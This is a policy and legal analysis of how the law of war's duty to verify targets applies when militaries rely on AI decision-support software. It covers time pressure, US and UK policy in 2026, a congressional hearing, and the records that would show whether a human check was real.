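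The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade led to an early opinion on faulty target data. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. But the committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A military can therefore fail in its duty even if no individual involved has committed a crime.

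The committee added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily show that they are inadequate. That is reasonable for a short list of targets, but after thousands of attacks an investigator would also want to know whether the failures shared a problem, such as an old record, that a feasible check would have caught.

The supervisor needs to know how long the decision can wait, which depends on the target, the enemy and the supervisor's own headquarters.

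### Time pressure that a force creates for itself

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that it matters in law whether a party created its own time pressure. A headquarters that decides to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war chose its deadline, unlike a Patriot crew that believes a missile is one minute away. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but the concept is "not infinitely elastic". If a party's own choice of an AI-enabled method leaves less time to verify targets, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for not verifying them.

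This is an advocacy group's interpretation, not a court's ruling, and a military lawyer could object that speed is a military consideration. Striking everything at once may destroy launchers before they fire or disperse, which could save lives, including civilian ones. Since "feasible" allows for military considerations, the tempo a commander chooses is relevant to what is feasible.

The objection seems right for some targets but not for a whole list. Suppose the list includes 100 buildings, and a proper check of each would take half an hour. Ten analysts could finish in

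100 × 30 / 10 = 300 minutes, or five hours.

The force could strike the launchers immediately and the buildings five hours later. If it would lose nothing important by waiting, the checks were feasible. If one of the buildings is a command post whose staff will leave after the first explosion, the commander has a reason not to wait to strike that building, but the reason doesn't apply to the other 99. A commander who cites tempo as an excuse should therefore identify what the force would have lost by waiting to strike that particular target.

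What is feasible may also differ with rank. A junior officer who gets 72 seconds for each nomination may do everything feasible in that time. The commander who set the number of nominations and staff had weeks to plan and could have asked for more people, fewer targets or a later start. Because Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, a shortage of time can excuse the officer without excusing the commander.

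### Whether the existing rules are enough

Most people in this debate agree that the duties above apply to attacks planned with software, but they disagree about whether those duties are still effective when software does much of the preparation.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that these systems merely assist people. Using reports about the Israeli military's systems since October 2023, they argue that software has become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In her policy note, Dorsey adds that people often treat a system's errors as non-critical because they presume that a human will correct them. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to doubt that presumption. The case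 study is less solid because the Israeli military denies important parts of the reporting.

The ICRC shares the concern but accepts the tools. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and the system's users must comply with the law. This makes clear who is responsible, but it is less clear where a technical task ends. For example, "launcher" is a technical label, but a supervisor who accepts it may have largely settled the legal question of whether the object is a military objective.

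In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy describes a tool that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. The tool may flag a civilian with a disability because the training data didn't include their way of moving. If the flag matches what the supervisor already expected, the supervisor will probably miss the error. Greipl thinks lawyers tend to imagine a decision-maker who is perfectly rational and in control of the tool. She accepts that rules giving people more time to engage with an output may help, but thinks they are unlikely to be enough.

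A third position is that existing law and command responsibility suffice. The duty to verify isn't limited to particular technologies, so it already covers a commander who trusts an unreliable program, just as it covers one who trusts an unreliable informant. New rules would take years to negotiate and could give the impression that the old ones don't apply to software. The US Department of Defense took a similar approach to weapons. According to its *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), those who authorise or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

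The argument is stronger on what the law requires than on who will be held responsible for a breach. Under command responsibility, commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker acted intentionally or, on some readings, recklessly. An officer who honestly but carelessly approves a wrong target has therefore usually committed no war crime for which the commander could be liable. The state may still have broken its duty to take precautions, but outsiders can seldom prove that without the military's own files.

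Supporters can also argue that the tools help with precautions. The ICRC notes that some militaries already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one source among others, and that software could gather public information about where civilians are, help choose a less damaging weapon, track civilian movement or recognise the emblem on a hospital. Such tools would also raise the standard, because a precaution that takes two minutes is easier to call feasible than one that takes two days. A commander who switched off a working civilian-tracking tool would need a good reason.

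These positions are largely compatible. A tool that maps civilians well may improve one part of a nomination while another tool's high-confidence label makes the supervisor less careful about the rest. The law already requires the supervisor to consider both, but it doesn't describe what that consideration must include when the output comes from software.

### Whether advisory software needs rules of its own

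Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decision support is largely outside those talks. The working definition of November 2024 covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, so it excludes tools that only nominate targets for an officer to decide on.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Decision-support systems are also used in more phases of targeting, from drawing up lists to assessing the results, while autonomous weapons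 matter mainly when a mission is carried out. The legal concern with autonomous weapons is therefore whether users can foresee and control the effects, while the concern with decision support is whether users rely on the system so heavily that they become passive approvers.

They see three options for governments: add decision support to the existing talks on weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. They think the similarities and differences could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, and that any new effort learn from the debate on autonomous weapons.

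The differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support software seem to favour at least some separate rules. A common proposal for autonomous weapons would require that a person be able to intervene and switch the system off. A supervisor of decision-support software can already refuse an output, but the problem is knowing when to. Requiring the system to show the date and origin of each report would address that problem, but such a rule would be an odd fit in a treaty about weapons.

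States could also act without a new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The ICRC thinks these reviews should include decision-support software that affects how forces use weapons. A review could attach conditions, for example that nobody may nominate a building as a target from imagery more than 30 days old. Human Rights Watch cautions that reviewers can't do this properly if militaries field systems faster than anyone can test them, and that withdrawing a system after it proves unreliable is not a sufficient safeguard.

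UN discussion of military AI is at an early stage. The General Assembly asked for states' views in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, and a later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used these exchanges to call for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until governments agree on safeguards. Other recent commitments, such as the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, are voluntary. Human Rights Watch argues that their language of "responsibility" is too abstract and may obscure states' existing duties.

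### US policy in 2026

The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) cites remotely operated armed drones as an example of a semi-autonomous system.

The directive covers some advisory functions, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, provided that the operator selects the target. But it is a weapons policy and does not set a general standard for checking the output of software like Maven, which may nominate a target for any of a dozen weapons or for none. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that even some weapons count as semi-autonomous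 by policy alone. Their classification depends on people following the rule that reserves target selection for a human, so the quality of that human's check matters more.

The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, including one that personnel should use appropriate judgement and care. The principles don't specify how much judgement an output needs. It has been unclear how much they matter in practice since 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. He told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the order implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. If any lawful use is allowed, most of the limits, including the duty to verify, have to come from the law of war.

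Sources disagree about what the January strategy changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says it "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons, but AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) in June still described the 2023 directive as current. It seems more likely that the strategy left the directive in force while strongly pushing commanders and officials to move faster.

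The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for faster adoption of AI and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revokes some Biden administration restrictions. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that the memorandum orders the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Tan reports that the update was still pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and two weeks later Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force. The memorandum's requirement that the government's AI be reliable and controllable applies to the software rather than to the person checking it.

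A less public change, the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its joint targeting doctrine, may matter more to supervisors. The doctrine is the official procedure for deciding what to attack. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is human-on-the-loop oversight. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

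The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't provide them. A Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, quotes its warning to forces not to rely too much on AI results without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future, but the scope of the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. If approving the strike is critical and dropping 380 of 400 candidates is not, the assurance covers only the last step. Because the Pentagon has not published the revision, outsiders can't see whether it defines which decisions are critical.

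Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026. That work affects what a supervisor can feasibly check, because a supervisor can learn who lives beside a target only if someone has the job of finding out. Cuts had left one person doing that job at US Central Command before the strike on the school in Minab. It is hard to fault an individual supervisor for not consulting specialists who are no longer there, but the command chose to do without them.

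Congress has not settled what makes a check adequate either. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

### British policy

In November 2024, the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It applies to AI across defence, so it covers advisory software as well as weapons. It puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022, one of which requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life.

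| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Party to Additional Protocol I | No, bound by custom | Yes |
| Main policy | Directive 3000.09 (2023), under revision | JSP 936 (2024) |
| Covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI across defence, including advisory software |
| Central requirement | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Named responsibility, risk assessment, understanding of outputs |
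| Sets a minimum check for one output | No | No |

The British policy fits decision support better, because a supervisor who doesn't understand an output fails to meet a stated principle even if no weapon is involved. But "appropriately understand" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither policy specifies how much evidence a supervisor must look at before accepting a nomination.

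British forces face the same pressure for speed. In 2025 they tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, the project's backers presented it as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. If an officer using such a system in a war had only minutes to verify a building, the officer's superiors would have to explain under Article 57 why more time was not feasible.

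### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions decision-support systems by name and says that experts disagree about whether current legal mechanisms are sufficient. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a contractor, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' arguments than of how the military works.

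Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the commission that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. Her point follows from the ICRC's description of a rubber stamp. A button gives the supervisor the power to stop an attack, but the supervisor also needs information that could justify stopping it and enough time to consider that information. A log of the click proves that someone had the power, but not that they had the information or the time.

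Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about auditing, which could help show whether the supervisor had the information and time to judge whether an output made sense.

### Records that would show whether a check was real

An investigator needs to reconstruct what a supervisor knew, could have learned and had time to learn. A signature on a finished nomination doesn't help establish any of this. The software could automatically save most of the necessary records.

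| Question | Useful record | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the supervisor know? | A copy of the screen at the time, with warnings, dates, model version and threshold | The supervisor may not have read all of it |
| What could the supervisor have found out? | Sources within reach, requests sent, and when the answers arrived | It leaves out sources the staff did not know about |
| How much time was there? | When the output arrived, the deadline, who set it and why, and the length of the queue | Staff may give the same reason for every deadline |
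| Did the check affect anything? | Refusals, corrections and delays, with the evidence behind them | A correct output may need no change |

The order of events can reveal more than the total time. Suppose two supervisors each accept a nomination for a building. The first opens it at 14:02, accepts it at 14:03 and writes "valid military objective". An image requested at 14:20 is later added to the file. The second opens it at 14:02, asks at 14:04 for an image newer than the one in the file, receives it at 14:31 and accepts the nomination at 14:35. Both files end up with a recent image and an approval, but only the second supervisor could have decided differently because of the image. In the first case, someone could still have stopped the strike because of the image, but only if they looked at it before the weapon was released.

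The system has to save a copy of the supervisor's screen at the moment of the decision. Because databases and models change, a screen rebuilt a month later may show a warning the supervisor never saw or omit one that was there. The log should also record any changes made to it, so that nobody can add a reason undetected after learning that a target was a school.

With such copies, investigators could test what a reasonable supervisor would have done. They could give the file to ten trained officers without telling them the outcome, and mix it with files on targets that turned out to be correct so that the officers don't expect a mistake. If eight of the ten ask for a newer image, the original supervisor probably should have asked too. If none does, blaming the supervisor makes little sense, and the investigators should look at the training and the interface.

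Access may be a bigger obstacle than storage. Human Rights Watch lists classified information, trade secrets and missing documentation among the reasons these systems are opaque. A contract can require the supplier to keep old model versions and let investigators examine them. Secrecy is harder to resolve, since an enemy who obtained a complete log would learn which sources the force has and what it failed to notice. This is a good reason to restrict access to the records, but an inspector general with the right clearance could still use them.

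The file should also include decisions by the supervisor's superiors, such as the order that set the number of targets, the staffing for that shift and any permission to use records flagged as old. If a headquarters keeps only the final approvals, an investigator will be able to identify who approved an output but not who decided how much time that person had to check it.
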